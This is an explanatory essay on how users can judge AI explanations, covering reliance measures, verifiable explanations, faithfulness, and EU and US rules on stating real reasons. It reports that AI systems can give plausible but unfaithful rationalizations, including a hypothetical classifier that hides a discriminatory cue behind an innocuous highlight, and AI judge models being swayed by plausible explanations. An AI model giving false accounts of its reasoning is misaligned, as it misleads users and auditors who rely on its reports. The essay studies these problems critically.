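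Users can also apply this theory to check how they respond to explanations. A rational reader's beliefs have to average out to the base rate. In the X-ray example with faithful explanations, 84 cases at 0.857 and 16 at 0.50 average 0.80. An explanation can therefore raise confidence in some cases only if it would lower it in others. Frequent small rises are reasonable if occasional large falls balance them, but a reader who nearly always becomes much more confident after reading an explanation is giving explanations too much weight.

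Selecting what to show people can also help them. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) shows that both sides can gain when firms or political campaigns choose what to tell each person, though the outcome depends partly on how wary the audience is. Guo and Spiess assume that the software's designer wants the reader to make good decisions. Using data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis, they found that showing up to ten facts chosen for each home cut losses by more than half compared with showing the same facts for every home. It also did better than showing all 43 characteristics other than price. Like the salesman, the housing software chooses what to show, but it chooses facts that correct the reader's mistakes. Guo and Spiess note that a designer with other aims could use it to deceive people, mainly by leaving out the most relevant facts.

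### What an explanation can tell an ideal reader

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, argue that researchers should judge explanations by how much they improve decisions, and they define three ways to measure this:

- The *theoretic value* is the most that anyone could gain by telling individual cases apart. It is the difference between the score of an ideal reader who has the full inputs for each case and that of an ideal reader who knows only the base rate.
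- The *human-complementary value* is the part of that gain which people's own decisions don't already capture.
- The *behavioral value* is how much people's results change when an experimenter gives them the explanation.

The theoretic value is a property of the task, so it is the same for every type of explanation. If it is small, no explanation can help much. In an example based on hospital records, a doctor decides whether to perform a biopsy and scores 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for one that doesn't, and 0.5 for no biopsy. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of what an ideal reader could score without looking at any patient's data. The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, although the "human" decisions came from applying rules to radiologists' reports. Most of the possible gain lay in the patients' data, and four common types of explanation contributed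 little of it by themselves.

Guo and colleagues also prove a result that seems to make explanations pointless. An ideal reader who already has the model's inputs and its prediction gains nothing from an explanation. The proof assumes that the software generates the explanation from the inputs and the prediction alone, so identical inputs and predictions always produce identical explanations. Take all the cases with a certain image and the answer "pneumonia". They all come with the same outline, including the ones where the answer is wrong. In symbols:

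P(inputs, prediction, explanation | truth) = P(explanation | inputs, prediction) × P(inputs, prediction | truth)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the truth, so it is the same for right and wrong answers. The explanation therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 for anyone who has already made full use of the image and the answer. The ratio would still be 1 if the wording varied randomly, as long as the variation was unrelated to the truth.

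The doctor in the earlier example got a ratio of 1.5 from a faithful outline because she isn't an ideal reader. She uses the outline instead of analyzing the image exhaustively. An ideal reader would already have noticed whatever made the image misleading.

The proof also assumes that the reader has everything the model used, which is often false. A chatbot may search the web, or read a patient's entire file while the doctor sees only the X-ray. Suppose the file contains a blood test that is positive for 80% of the system's right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. A truthful report of a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 2.7 and raises the probability that the answer is right from 0.80 to 0.91. If the explanation would claim a positive result whatever the file contained, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.80. The explanation helps the doctor only if it reports the test truthfully,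 but the test doesn't have to be what drove the system's answer.

Guo and colleagues recognise a version of this limit in their own method. Complex data such as images can make an ideal reader look unrealistically good, so they group similar cases before estimating the ideal reader's score. If the model and the explanation still use the original, more detailed data, the explanation may contain information that the ideal reader lacks, and the result no longer holds.

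But a model may have gained knowledge in training that the user lacks. For example, a chatbot might warn of a drug interaction the user has never heard of. The proof still holds in theory, because its ideal reader knows every statistical relationship between inputs and outcomes, including this interaction. The actual user doesn't, and the warning may be the most useful part of the answer. Guo and colleagues accept that giving people explanations makes sense only if those people fall short of this ideal, and they describe how explanations could help readers who misread the inputs or make poor choices given what they believe.

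So the proof sets no practical limit on what a user can learn from a chatbot's explanation. It does imply that any benefit must come from a fact the user lacked or from analysis the user couldn't or wouldn't do.

Guo and colleagues applied their measures to two published experiments and found a large difference between tasks. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the AI raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlap. The AI was much better at the task than the participants, so anything that persuaded them to follow it more often would have improved their scores. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations changed their accuracy by between -2 and +1 points. Guo and colleagues had calculated that those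 explanations added almost no information to what people's own decisions already reflected.

### Accepting too many answers, or the wrong ones

The random highlights show why accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether an explanation helped. People can do better because they accept more answers from a good system, or because they get better at spotting its mistakes. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to separate the two by measuring how often people follow the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own judgement.

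Suppose the doctor and the X-ray system disagree on 100 images about whether the patient has pneumonia, so exactly one of them is right each time. Half of the images are clear, and the system is right on about 80% of those. The other half are blurred, and the system is right on about 40% of those. An ideal decision-maker would follow the system on the clear images and the doctor on the blurred ones, and would be right about 70 times. Someone who always followed the system would be right about 60 times.

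The real doctor follows the system on 40 clear images and 20 blurred ones, and is right 60 times, 10 fewer than the ideal. To explain this gap, the doctor is compared in the framework with an ideal decision-maker who must also follow the system exactly 60 times. That decision-maker would follow it on all 50 clear images and 10 blurred ones, and would be right 68 times. The doctor therefore loses 2 correct decisions by following the system too often (*reliance loss*) and 8 by following it on the wrong images (*discrimination loss*). Discrimination loss measures poor discernment, so telling this doctor to trust the system less would do little to reduce it.

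Guo, Wu and colleagues applied the framework to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with AI advice. Explanations had improved people's results when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, and the original team suspected over-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues also found that people followed the AI too often, but this lowered their results very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on. The ideal decision-maker's score was estimated from the same data, which tends to make that score too high and could exaggerate this kind of loss. Guo, Wu and colleagues report reaching the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate.

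In a reanalysis of the hotel review experiment, people who saw the AI's accuracy and people who saw highlighted words lost about the same amount by following the AI too often or too rarely, but those who saw its accuracy were better at choosing when to follow it. The suggested reason is that an accuracy figure shows how often the AI's answers are right, whereas highlights describe only how the AI reached them.

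*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Adding explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, and people accepted 74.6% of right advice with explanations and 69.9% without. But the effect on acceptance did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so there is no evidence here that explanations helped people tell the two apart. Such an increase in acceptance improves results if the advice is usually right, but would worsen them if it were usually wrong.

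The effect also appears when the readers are AI systems. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) describes a test of 14 models that could be used to grade answers. Plausible explanations made the models reject right answers less often, by about 11 percentage points, and wrong answers less often by a similar amount, so on average the models had lowered their standard for accepting an answer. Empty text in the form of an explanation had a small effect in the opposite direction, so the content persuaded the models, not just the presence of a paragraph. People may respond differently to empty text.

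### Judging the decision or the result

Fok and Weld call reliance *outcome-graded* when it is judged by whether the answer proved right. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), for example, adopts a definition based on people's ability to "discriminate correct and incorrect AI advice" and act accordingly. Fok and Weld contrast this with *strategy-graded reliance*, which is appropriate when a person accepts the AI's answer because it has a better chance of being right than the person's own.

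Grading reliance on an AI by its outcome has drawn two objections. Nobody can apply the standard until the result is known, and identical decisions can get opposite grades. Suppose an AI recommends approving two loan applications that contain exactly the same information, and the loan officer follows both recommendations. If one borrower repays and the other defaults, then by this standard she was right to rely on the AI for the first loan and wrong for the second, although she had no way of knowing which borrower would default.

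Good reliance by this standard doesn't guarantee good results either. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories and are right 80% and 50% of the time on their own. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but both can always tell when it is right. They accept its right answers and solve the rest themselves, so both have nearly perfect outcome-graded reliance. Yet Avery gets 82% of the images right and Blake only 55%.

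Strategy grading is the better standard for a single decision, and it agrees with the reliance threshold. Fok and Weld's rule of following whoever is more likely to be right is the special case in which all mistakes are equally bad. It is hard to decide what information the person should have used. Fok and Weld list the AI's past performance, the details of the case, the recommendation itself and the explanation. A photographer who knows that automatic exposure fails in snow can do better than one who knows only that it usually works. Someone who followed a reasonable rule based on poor estimates of the AI's accuracy would also pass under strategy grading, even if the results were bad.

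Outcomes are still necessary for judging discernment over many decisions. One patient's result is weak evidence of whether the doctor was wise to treat, but if she accepts the AI's wrong answers as readily as its right ones across 500 patients, her discernment is poor. To measure discernment, experimenters have to know which answers were right.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

An obvious objection is that no doctor knows that an explanation looks good for 60% of wrong answers. Most users don't even know the base rate for the kind of question they are asking. A formula that needs four unknown numbers may seem falsely precise.

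The doctor doesn't need precise figures, though, because she only needs to know whether the probability is above or below her threshold. In the X-ray example, the probability after a good-looking explanation is between 0.80 and 0.857 whatever share of the explanations is faithful, so she can decide without knowing that share. After a poor-looking explanation, the probability is between 0.50 and 0.80, and she needs to know only whether the share is above or below one in nine.

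A hospital could also estimate the probabilities without calculating a likelihood ratio. Someone would rate the explanations in 100 past cases as good-looking or poor-looking before learning the outcomes, and the hospital would then count the right answers in each group. If the results matched the hypothetical figures for faithful explanations, 72 of the 84 answers with good-looking explanations would be right, as would 8 of the 16 with poor-looking ones. Allowing for chance, the true rate would probably lie between 77% and 92% for good-looking explanations and between 28% and 72% for poor-looking ones. Although wide, these ranges fall on opposite sides of 75%, so 100 cases would be enough to justify treating the two groups differently.

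This works only if the hospital finds out what was wrong with every patient in the sample. If it follows up only the patients doctors treated, it will have too few cases where the doctor rejected the system's answer. The counts also stop being reliable when the vendor updates the model, because a new version may write more plausible explanations for wrong answers.

For many questions, nobody will ever know the right answer. A manager who asks a chatbot which of two job candidates to hire can't find out how the rejected candidate would have done. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) proposes judging such a recommendation by how well it survives changes to the question. The procedure repeats the question unchanged, rewords it or reverses the order of the options, adds realistic details, and then moves to broader or related situations. A recommendation that changes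 when the options swap places gets the lowest rating, and one that survives every change gets the highest. Higher ratings were associated with greater agreement among independent people for all seven models tested, and the association was statistically significant for six.

People can agree on a wrong answer, and a system can repeat one consistently. A system that always reacts to the scanner mark would give the same answer every time someone submitted the image. A consistency test is therefore more useful for exposing a bad recommendation than for confirming a good one. Anyone can run a rough version by asking the question again in a new conversation with the options in reverse order. If the chatbot now favours the other option and defends it just as persuasively, its arguments on this question have a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning they provide little evidence for either option.

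Some users have no record of past answers, no knowledge of the subject and no way to test the system. Guo, Ustun and Hullman conclude that such a person has no basis for judging either the prediction or the explanation. An explanation could help only if it directly conveyed how likely the answer was to be right, and the user would still need a reason to believe it. It is sensible for this user to ignore how polished the explanation is and decide based on whatever is known about the system's accuracy. If nothing is known about that either, the user should act on the answer only when being wrong would do little harm.

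## When does it matter whether the stated reasons are the real ones?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether 8,051 is prime, and it answers that it isn't, because 83 × 97 = 8,051. The model may have remembered the answer from its training and produced the multiplication only afterwards, which would make the explanation a rationalization. This doesn't matter to the user, who can check the multiplication. If it is correct, 8,051 is not prime, however the model reached its answer.

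If the same user instead wants to know whether she can trust the chatbot with the next number on her list, she needs to know how it got this answer. The multiplication doesn't show that. If the chatbot had memorized the answer for 8,051, it may fail on a less familiar number.

An explanation can serve as an *argument* for the answer or as a *report* on how the system reached it. An explanation that supports the answer is a good argument even if the system reached the answer some other way, which would make the explanation a false report.

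### Explanations that let the user check the answer

A *verifiable explanation* lets the user check the answer with less effort than working it out alone. Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they do this. In their main example, an AI answers whether any route leads from a maze's entrance to its exit, and it explains a "yes" by drawing one. A person can check the answer by following the line to see whether it crosses a wall. Without the drawing, she would have to trust the AI, ignore it or solve the maze herself.

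This can make an AI useful to someone who is better at the task than it is. Suppose 100 mazes each have a route, the AI finds it in 60, and the person would solve 80% of any batch by herself. She accepts the 60 valid routes and solves 32 of the other 40. Together they solve 92, more than either would alone.

Fok and Weld compare the maze to NP-complete problems, a class of mathematical problems whose solutions probably take exponentially long to find but are quick to check. One such problem asks whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no line joins two points of the same colour. A network of 100 points has 3^100 possible colourings, a number with 48 digits. But anyone can check a proposed colouring, known as a *certificate*, by looking at each line once, which takes 300 looks for a network with 300 lines. A valid certificate proves that three colours are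 enough, even if the person who proposed it was guessing.

A valid colouring proves that three colours are enough, but a faulty one doesn't prove that more are needed. Fok and Weld acknowledge the same asymmetry in the maze, where a drawn route that crosses a wall doesn't rule out another route. An AI that answers that there is no route can't support its answer by drawing one.

Small changes to the task can also make checking harder. Suppose the maze has three exits and the AI has to say which has the shortest route. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the route to the recommended exit would help little, because the user would still have to find the other two routes. They predict that drawing the shortest route to each exit would help. Even then, the user would have to trust that the AI hadn't missed a shorter one.

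Explanations in the same format can differ in whether they let a reader check the AI's answer. Fok and Weld give two examples that both use highlighted text. In one, the AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a passage from a trusted source that says so, which is enough to confirm the answer. In the other, it wrongly classifies a film review as positive. The review opens with praise for the special effects but ends by calling the film terrible. Highlighting the praise might faithfully show why the AI made the mistake, but the reader can't check the classification without reading the rest of the review, which is the work the AI was supposed to save her.

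The Einstein example also shows why a citation can be useful when the model didn't get its answer from the cited document. If the user opens the document, finds the answer there and trusts the source, she is no worse off because of the post-rationalization.

### The evidence for verifiability

Fok and Weld collected 29 results from published experiments on decisions made with AI advice. For each one, they recorded whether the explanation let people check the answer and whether it led to *complementary performance*, meaning the person and the AI did better together than either did alone.

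| Could people check the answer? | Typical tasks | Results | Better than either alone | Not better | Unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Trivia, questions answered from Wikipedia, mazes, multiple-choice questions with an interactive AI | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No | Predicting reoffending, income or loan repayment; spotting fake reviews; treating sepsis | 24 | 0 | 21 | 3 |

In the three unclear cases, people who saw the AI's explanations outperformed both the AI and people working alone. But people who saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores did too, so the explanations may have added nothing.

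This split is weaker evidence than it looks. The results were already known when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking, and some of their decisions are debatable. For example, they count a written rationale for multiple-choice questions about a long document as uncheckable in one study, but an interactive rationale for similar questions as checkable in another. Two of the five successes involved interactive explanations, so the interaction may account for some of the benefit. Complementary performance is also a demanding standard. An explanation that raised a doctor's accuracy from 70% to 85% would not meet that standard if the AI alone scored 90%.

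Research on groups of people also supports the theory. Fok and Weld draw on the psychologists Laughlin and Adamopoulos, who studied when one member of a group can demonstrate a right answer to the others. The group needs a shared system of words or mathematics and enough information to solve the problem. The members who can't solve it need to know enough to recognise a solution, and whoever has solved it needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. Users of AI often lack the knowledge to recognise a solution. For example, a valid proof in advanced mathematics is useless as an argument to someone who can't follow it, unless she can pass it to someone who can.

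### Is faithfulness irrelevant to decisions?

Fok and Weld call faithfulness "largely irrelevant" to decisions made with AI advice. An unfaithful explanation can still let someone verify the answer, as when a person solves a problem by intuition and then works out a sound justification. The numerical weights of a large linear model faithfully describe how it reached its answer, but nobody could practically use them to check whether the answer is right.

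They limit this claim to a single decision. They accept that faithful explanations may teach people over time what a system can do, and that explanations may suit debugging and audits better than individual decisions. They also accept that verifiability is a matter of degree. A drawing of 90% of the route through a maze would still save a lot of work. No explanation can confirm a prediction about something partly random, such as whether a defendant will reoffend.

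Fok and Weld also concede that an explanation sometimes exposes a flaw, which is harder to reconcile with the claim. For example, a system that diagnoses lung cancer might highlight something outside the lung. They think this happens too rarely to improve results on most tasks. But it can only happen if the explanation is faithful, because a system that relied on something outside the lung but highlighted lung tissue would give the user no warning. Faithfulness therefore matters little when the user can check the answer directly, and much more when she can only check it by noticing a bad basis.

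Jacovi and Goldberg argue that someone who asks an AI for an explanation wants to understand how the system decided, so she can judge for herself whether the steps make sense. She isn't hoping to be persuaded that the answer is right, even when it is. A system built to give plausible explanations is therefore designed for a goal that its user doesn't share. Jacovi and Goldberg compare such a system's explanation of a wrong answer to an intentional lie rather than an innocent mistake, and conclude that pursuing plausibility is an ethical issue.

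This account of users is too narrow, since a person with a maze may only want to know whether there is a way out. But the ethical worry applies to every explanation the user can't check, because she has to judge it mostly by how plausible it seems.

The two positions are closer than they appear. Jacovi and Goldberg propose a system that answers from the full text, selects some of the words as highlights, and then confirms that it would give the same answer from those words alone. They accept these highlights even though the system selects them after answering, because users will take them as evidence for the answer and not as its cause. But the last step confirms only that the words lead the model to the same answer, whereas Fok and Weld use "verification" to mean that a person can tell whether the answer is right. Highlights for a wrong answer could pass Jacovi and Goldberg's check without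 helping the reader spot the mistake.

Herrewijnen and colleagues want people to evaluate a language model's explanations as arguments rather than treat them as faithful accounts of its reasoning. But they also write that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon". Taken literally, these claims conflict. A user can safely act on 83 × 97 = 8,051 whether or not it reflects how the model got the answer. A faithful explanation can also be unsafe to act on, because it can accompany a wrong answer.

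The claims are compatible if they concern different uses. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that language models could put technical explanations into ordinary words for non-experts, but they warn that a model doing this may leave out causes or invent them, and a reader who doesn't understand the original would be unlikely to notice. That reader relies on the model's version as a report of the original, so it has to be faithful.

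They also suggest that a model could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. If the model gives no verdict, it can't misstate the basis of one, and the doctor can check each point against the patient's records. The model could still select its evidence badly, but that would be a flaw in its argument rather than a false report of its reasoning. Their warning is sound if it means that nobody can safely rely on an unfaithful explanation as a report of how the model reached its answer. They test neither claim in the paper, which is an opinion piece.

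### Relying on a good record

Often the user can't check the answer and has no faithful report of how the system reached it. Some philosophers argue that a good record of accuracy is enough. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and still use lithium to stabilize mood although nobody is sure why it helps. Theories about why a treatment should work have also misled doctors. London therefore opposes giving up accuracy to make a system easier to explain. He wants regulators to limit each system to tasks where tests have shown it to be accurate.

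Juan Durán and Nico Formanek reach a similar position in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). They draw on *reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't understand the process. They wrote about computer simulations, some of which involve too many steps for anyone to follow. Their grounds for considering a simulation reliable go beyond its history of successes and failures, and include testing the software against known results, checking that its findings survive changes in the assumptions, and expert knowledge.

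Critics of reliabilism reply that any process belongs to many categories with different success rates, an objection Earl Conee and Richard Feldman set out in 1998 as the "generality problem." It becomes a practical problem with the X-ray detector, which did much worse at a third hospital system than at the familiar ones. A doctor at a fourth can't tell which result to expect. A faithful explanation might show her that the detector is reacting to where an image was taken. London could answer that testing at the third hospital system revealed the poor performance without any explanation. But someone still has to decide which changes in equipment or patients call for a new test, and knowing what the detector actually relies on would help.

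An AI's track record also doesn't help a person tell which of its answers are wrong. Fok and Weld point out that a person who follows the AI only because of its past performance can't do better than the AI alone. This hardly matters in their example, where the AI is right 99.999% of the time and the person it advises is right 60% of the time, but it matters a great deal when the person could have caught some of the AI's mistakes.

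Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch make a different objection in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* (2021). They argue that patients should be able to take part in decisions about their treatment, and that a doctor who relies on an opaque system can't tell them the considerations behind its recommendation. A better track record wouldn't answer this objection, but a sound medical argument for the treatment might partly answer it, even if the system had reached its recommendation some other way.

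### When the user needs the true basis

A hospital that is about to replace its portable scanners needs to know whether its pneumonia detector depends on the marks those scanners leave on images. A convincing medical argument about one patient won't help the hospital predict the detector's next answers. Explanations modestly improve predictions of language models' answers, which suggests that even an incomplete explanation can help.

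The true basis also matters to an investigator looking for *unlawful discrimination*. In Jacovi and Goldberg's invented film review, the system reacts to "Iran" but highlights "disappointed" as its reason. They explain that training could cause this. People tend to avoid giving controversial reasons, such as a country, so training a system to imitate their highlights would encourage it to avoid them too. The explanation would then hide the discrimination she was looking for. She could still discover it without relying on the explanation, by changing "Iran" to "Hawaii", which reverses the verdict in this example.

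Someone contesting a decision may object that the system ignored something relevant or drew the wrong conclusion from what it considered. Jacovi and Goldberg note that highlights can support either complaint, but only if they show what the system used. They imagine a system that classifies a mixed review of a book holder as positive and highlights only the word "nice". A user who claims that the system ignored the product's sturdiness can't confirm this, because words outside the highlight may have influenced the verdict. People can also contest a decision on its merits without a report on the system, for example by showing a lender that they have always paid their debts, but they may not know which evidence to collect.

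A false explanation is especially harmful to someone trying to learn what to change. If a system rejects a loan applicant because of her debts but the lender blames her income, she may take a second job and still be rejected. Even a faithful explanation shows only how to change the system's answer. If the system awards points for a newer car, buying one might get her the loan without making her any more likely to repay it. Similarly, using a different scanner might change the X-ray system's diagnosis without curing the patient's pneumonia.

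### Legal duties to give the real reasons

European law gives people a right to a faithful report on some automated decisions. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), describes a case in which an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, by not giving the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court that had to enforce this finding asked the CJEU what the company should provide.

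In its judgment of 27 February 2025, the CJEU held that the company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because an algorithm isn't a concise or intelligible explanation. The court suggested that the company could state how far different data would have changed the result, which would also help the customer learn what to change. If the company believes the information includes trade secrets, it has to show them to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

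The ruling also covers explanations that don't match what the company did. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* reports that if the result Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer differed from the result of the actual profiling, the company has to explain the procedure that produced the actual result. According to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, the information must also relate to the individual case, so a general description of the company's methods isn't enough.

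Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, it applies when an organization uses a "high-risk" AI system in a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. That person can ask the organization for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes.

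It is less clear when people can use this right. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Act became generally applicable. The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for credit assessment and most other high-risk uses. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a company could argue that the right has no practical effect until those rules apply. For now, a person refused credit by an automated system has a more secure claim under the GDPR.

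In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires these reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason for the refusal. It has to disclose the actual reason even if the connection with creditworthiness is unclear, so it can't substitute a more plausible one. The Bureau's example is the age of the applicant's car. If an applicant passes the computer's score but a member of staff then rejects her, the reasons have to come from the staff member's review.

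The American duty is narrower than the European one. A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that she hadn't lived at her address long enough. It also doesn't have to list every factor, and the CFPB considers listing more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant.

Even accurate reasons can differ with the method used to choose them. The CFPB allows a lender to compare an applicant's points on each factor with the average for either applicants who just passed or all applicants. Suppose an applicant scores 10 points for length of residence and 12 for her debts. Applicants who just passed average 14 and 20, so she is 4 points short on residence and 8 short on debts, and her debts come first. All applicants average 22 and 21, so by that comparison she is 12 short on residence and 9 short on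 debts, and residence comes first. Both comparisons are faithful to the scoring system, but they suggest different priorities for improving her score.

The CFPB had also issued guidance on how these duties apply to AI. One circular, from 2022, dealt with complex algorithms. In another, the CFPB (2023) concluded that lenders could not use reasons from its sample checklist if those reasons didn't accurately identify the real ones. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*), but this did not remove the accuracy requirement from its interpretation of Regulation B.

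A separate rule change has made the true basis of lending decisions more important in discrimination cases. Under a doctrine called *disparate impact*, a policy that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful even if nobody intended to discriminate, so an investigator can begin by comparing approval rates. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the CFPB eliminated this test from Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau had already stopped using the doctrine and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. A faithful explanation from an AI system could provide some of that evidence by showing that the system used an applicant's ethnicity, though it wouldn't prove that the lender intended this. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework,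 Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* cautions that courts may not accept the CFPB's interpretation.

What a user should ask of an explanation depends on her purpose:

| Purpose | What it requires | Must the explanation be faithful? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding out whether this answer is right | An argument the user can check at less cost than solving the problem | No |
| Acting on an answer the user can't check | A good record on similar cases, and any warning that this case is different | Only if the warning has to come from the explanation |
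| Predicting the system's next answers | The factors it uses and how changes in them affect the answer | Yes, at least approximately |
| Finding unlawful discrimination | Every influential factor, including unstated ones; tests with altered inputs can reveal some of them | Yes, if it is used as evidence |
| Contesting how the system reached a decision | The data and procedure it applied to this person | Yes |
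| Learning how to get a different answer | The decisive factors and how far they would have to change | Yes |

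## What should a user conclude when the AI cites evidence they would not have chosen?

Suppose the doctor thinks a patient has pneumonia because the cloudy patch wasn't on last year's X-ray. The system also answers "pneumonia", but it marks faint lines in the other lung that she would have ignored. Should she be reassured that the system agrees with her, or worried about the evidence it cited?

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) separates agreement about a decision from agreement about the reasons for it. In its example, a parent is torn between a promotion and time with the children. One adviser recommends the family time because being present matters, and another recommends it because refusing now leaves the parent free for a bigger offer later. The paper examines which advisers people prefer on questions of value, where there may be no single right answer.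 For a diagnosis, a user can also ask how each combination of agreement or disagreement about the answer and the reasons affects the probability that the answer is right.

Assume for now that the AI's explanation is faithful. There are four cases:

| Same answer? | Same reasons? | What the user should conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | The answer has a little more support, but one misleading sign could have fooled both |
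| Yes | No | The answer has much more support, if both reasons are relevant and the user and the AI are unlikely to make the same mistakes |
| No | Yes | One of them has misjudged the shared evidence, so the user should recheck that step |
| No | No | The AI may have noticed something the user missed, or it may have used something irrelevant |

### Why independent reasons support an answer better

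Suppose, for illustration, that the doctor is right about 70% of images, the system is right about 80%, and the only possible answers are "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the doctor does equally well on the images the system gets right and the ones it gets wrong. Out of 100 images, both are right on 56 and both are wrong on 6, so when they agree, their answer has a 0.90 probability of being right (56 out of 62). They disagree on the other 38. The system is right on 24 of those and the doctor on 14, so when they disagree, the system's answer has a 0.63 probability of being right.

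Now suppose the doctor looks at the system's outline first, finds it convincing and repeats its answer. She would have done the same if the answer had been wrong, so her agreement leaves the probability at 0.80.

Goldman's *Experts* (2001) proves this for a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. In the X-ray case, the odds that the system is right are 4 to 1 before the doctor gives her opinion. If she is right 70% of the time and her errors are independent of the system's, her agreement has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3, which raises the odds to 9.3 to 1. A blind follower's agreement has a ratio of 1, so the odds stay at 4 to 1. Goldman points out that the ratio is also 1 for someone who copies only 40% of the time, as long as she copies wrong answers as readily as right ones. Most real cases lie between independence and blind copying. If the doctor agrees with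 75% of the system's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, she is still right 70% of the time, but her agreement raises the odds only to 6 to 1.

The philosopher Zach Barnett reaches a similar conclusion by asking what an observer could have predicted. If two people were certain to agree, their shared opinion is worth only as much as the opinion of one of them alone. *When experts disagree* (2006) objects that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that his proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower can provide evidence in at least one way, by choosing well whom to follow. A colleague who has tried several X-ray systems and now relies on only one gives the doctor some reason to trust it. But that is evidence about the system as a whole, and it doesn't grow each time the colleague repeats another of the system's diagnoses.

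Different reasons suggest that two opinions are independent, but they don't guarantee it. If someone has filed the X-ray under the wrong name, the doctor and the system can point to different parts of the image and both be wrong about the patient. Two chatbots that learned from much the same text can make the same mistake and defend it with different arguments.

A user can also add evidence after hearing the AI's reason. Goldman describes someone who listens to an expert's argument, thinks of objections the expert never considered and finds that none of them succeeds. The doctor does this if she sees the outlined patch, wonders whether it could be an old scar and rules that out with last year's X-ray. She started from the system's opinion, but she might have rejected it if the earlier X-ray had shown the same patch.

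Reasons that conflict should be treated differently from reasons that merely differ. If the doctor thinks the infection is only in the right lung and the system places it only in the left, at least one of them has misread the image, even if the patient does have pneumonia. In the discussion of *False majorities*, a LessWrong post, one commenter takes opposing arguments for the same position as a sign of rationalization, but adds that the intuition behind the position may still deserve some weight. The doctor should similarly count this agreement for something, but for less than 0.90.

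### When surprising evidence counts against an answer

People use their sense of which features matter to discredit an AI's answer, as Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Discrediting an answer this way is reasonable only where right answers rarely rest on the kind of evidence that surprised them.

Consider two imaginary tasks in which the AI is right 80% of the time. In one, nearly all right answers rest on a few well-known signs. The AI's evidence surprises the user in 5% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. In the other, many kinds of evidence can lead to a right answer, and the figures are 50% and 55%. For every 100 answers:

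| Task | Right answers with surprising evidence | Wrong answers with surprising evidence | Probability right after a surprise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few valid routes | 4 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 0.40 |
| Many valid routes | 40 of 80 | 11 of 20 | 0.78 |

With the earlier threshold of 0.75 for treating a patient at once, surprising evidence would change the decision in the task with few valid routes but not in the task with many. But wrong answers come with surprising evidence more often in the task with many routes (55% against 30%), so a user who remembers only the AI's mistakes could easily conclude that such evidence is a worse sign there. To see that it isn't, she would also have to notice how often the AI was right for reasons she hadn't expected.

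Looking for pneumonia on an X-ray offers relatively few routes to the answer, because the signs should be in or around the lungs. Finding out why a computer program crashes offers more, since the cause may show up in the code, an error log or the time of day the crashes happen.

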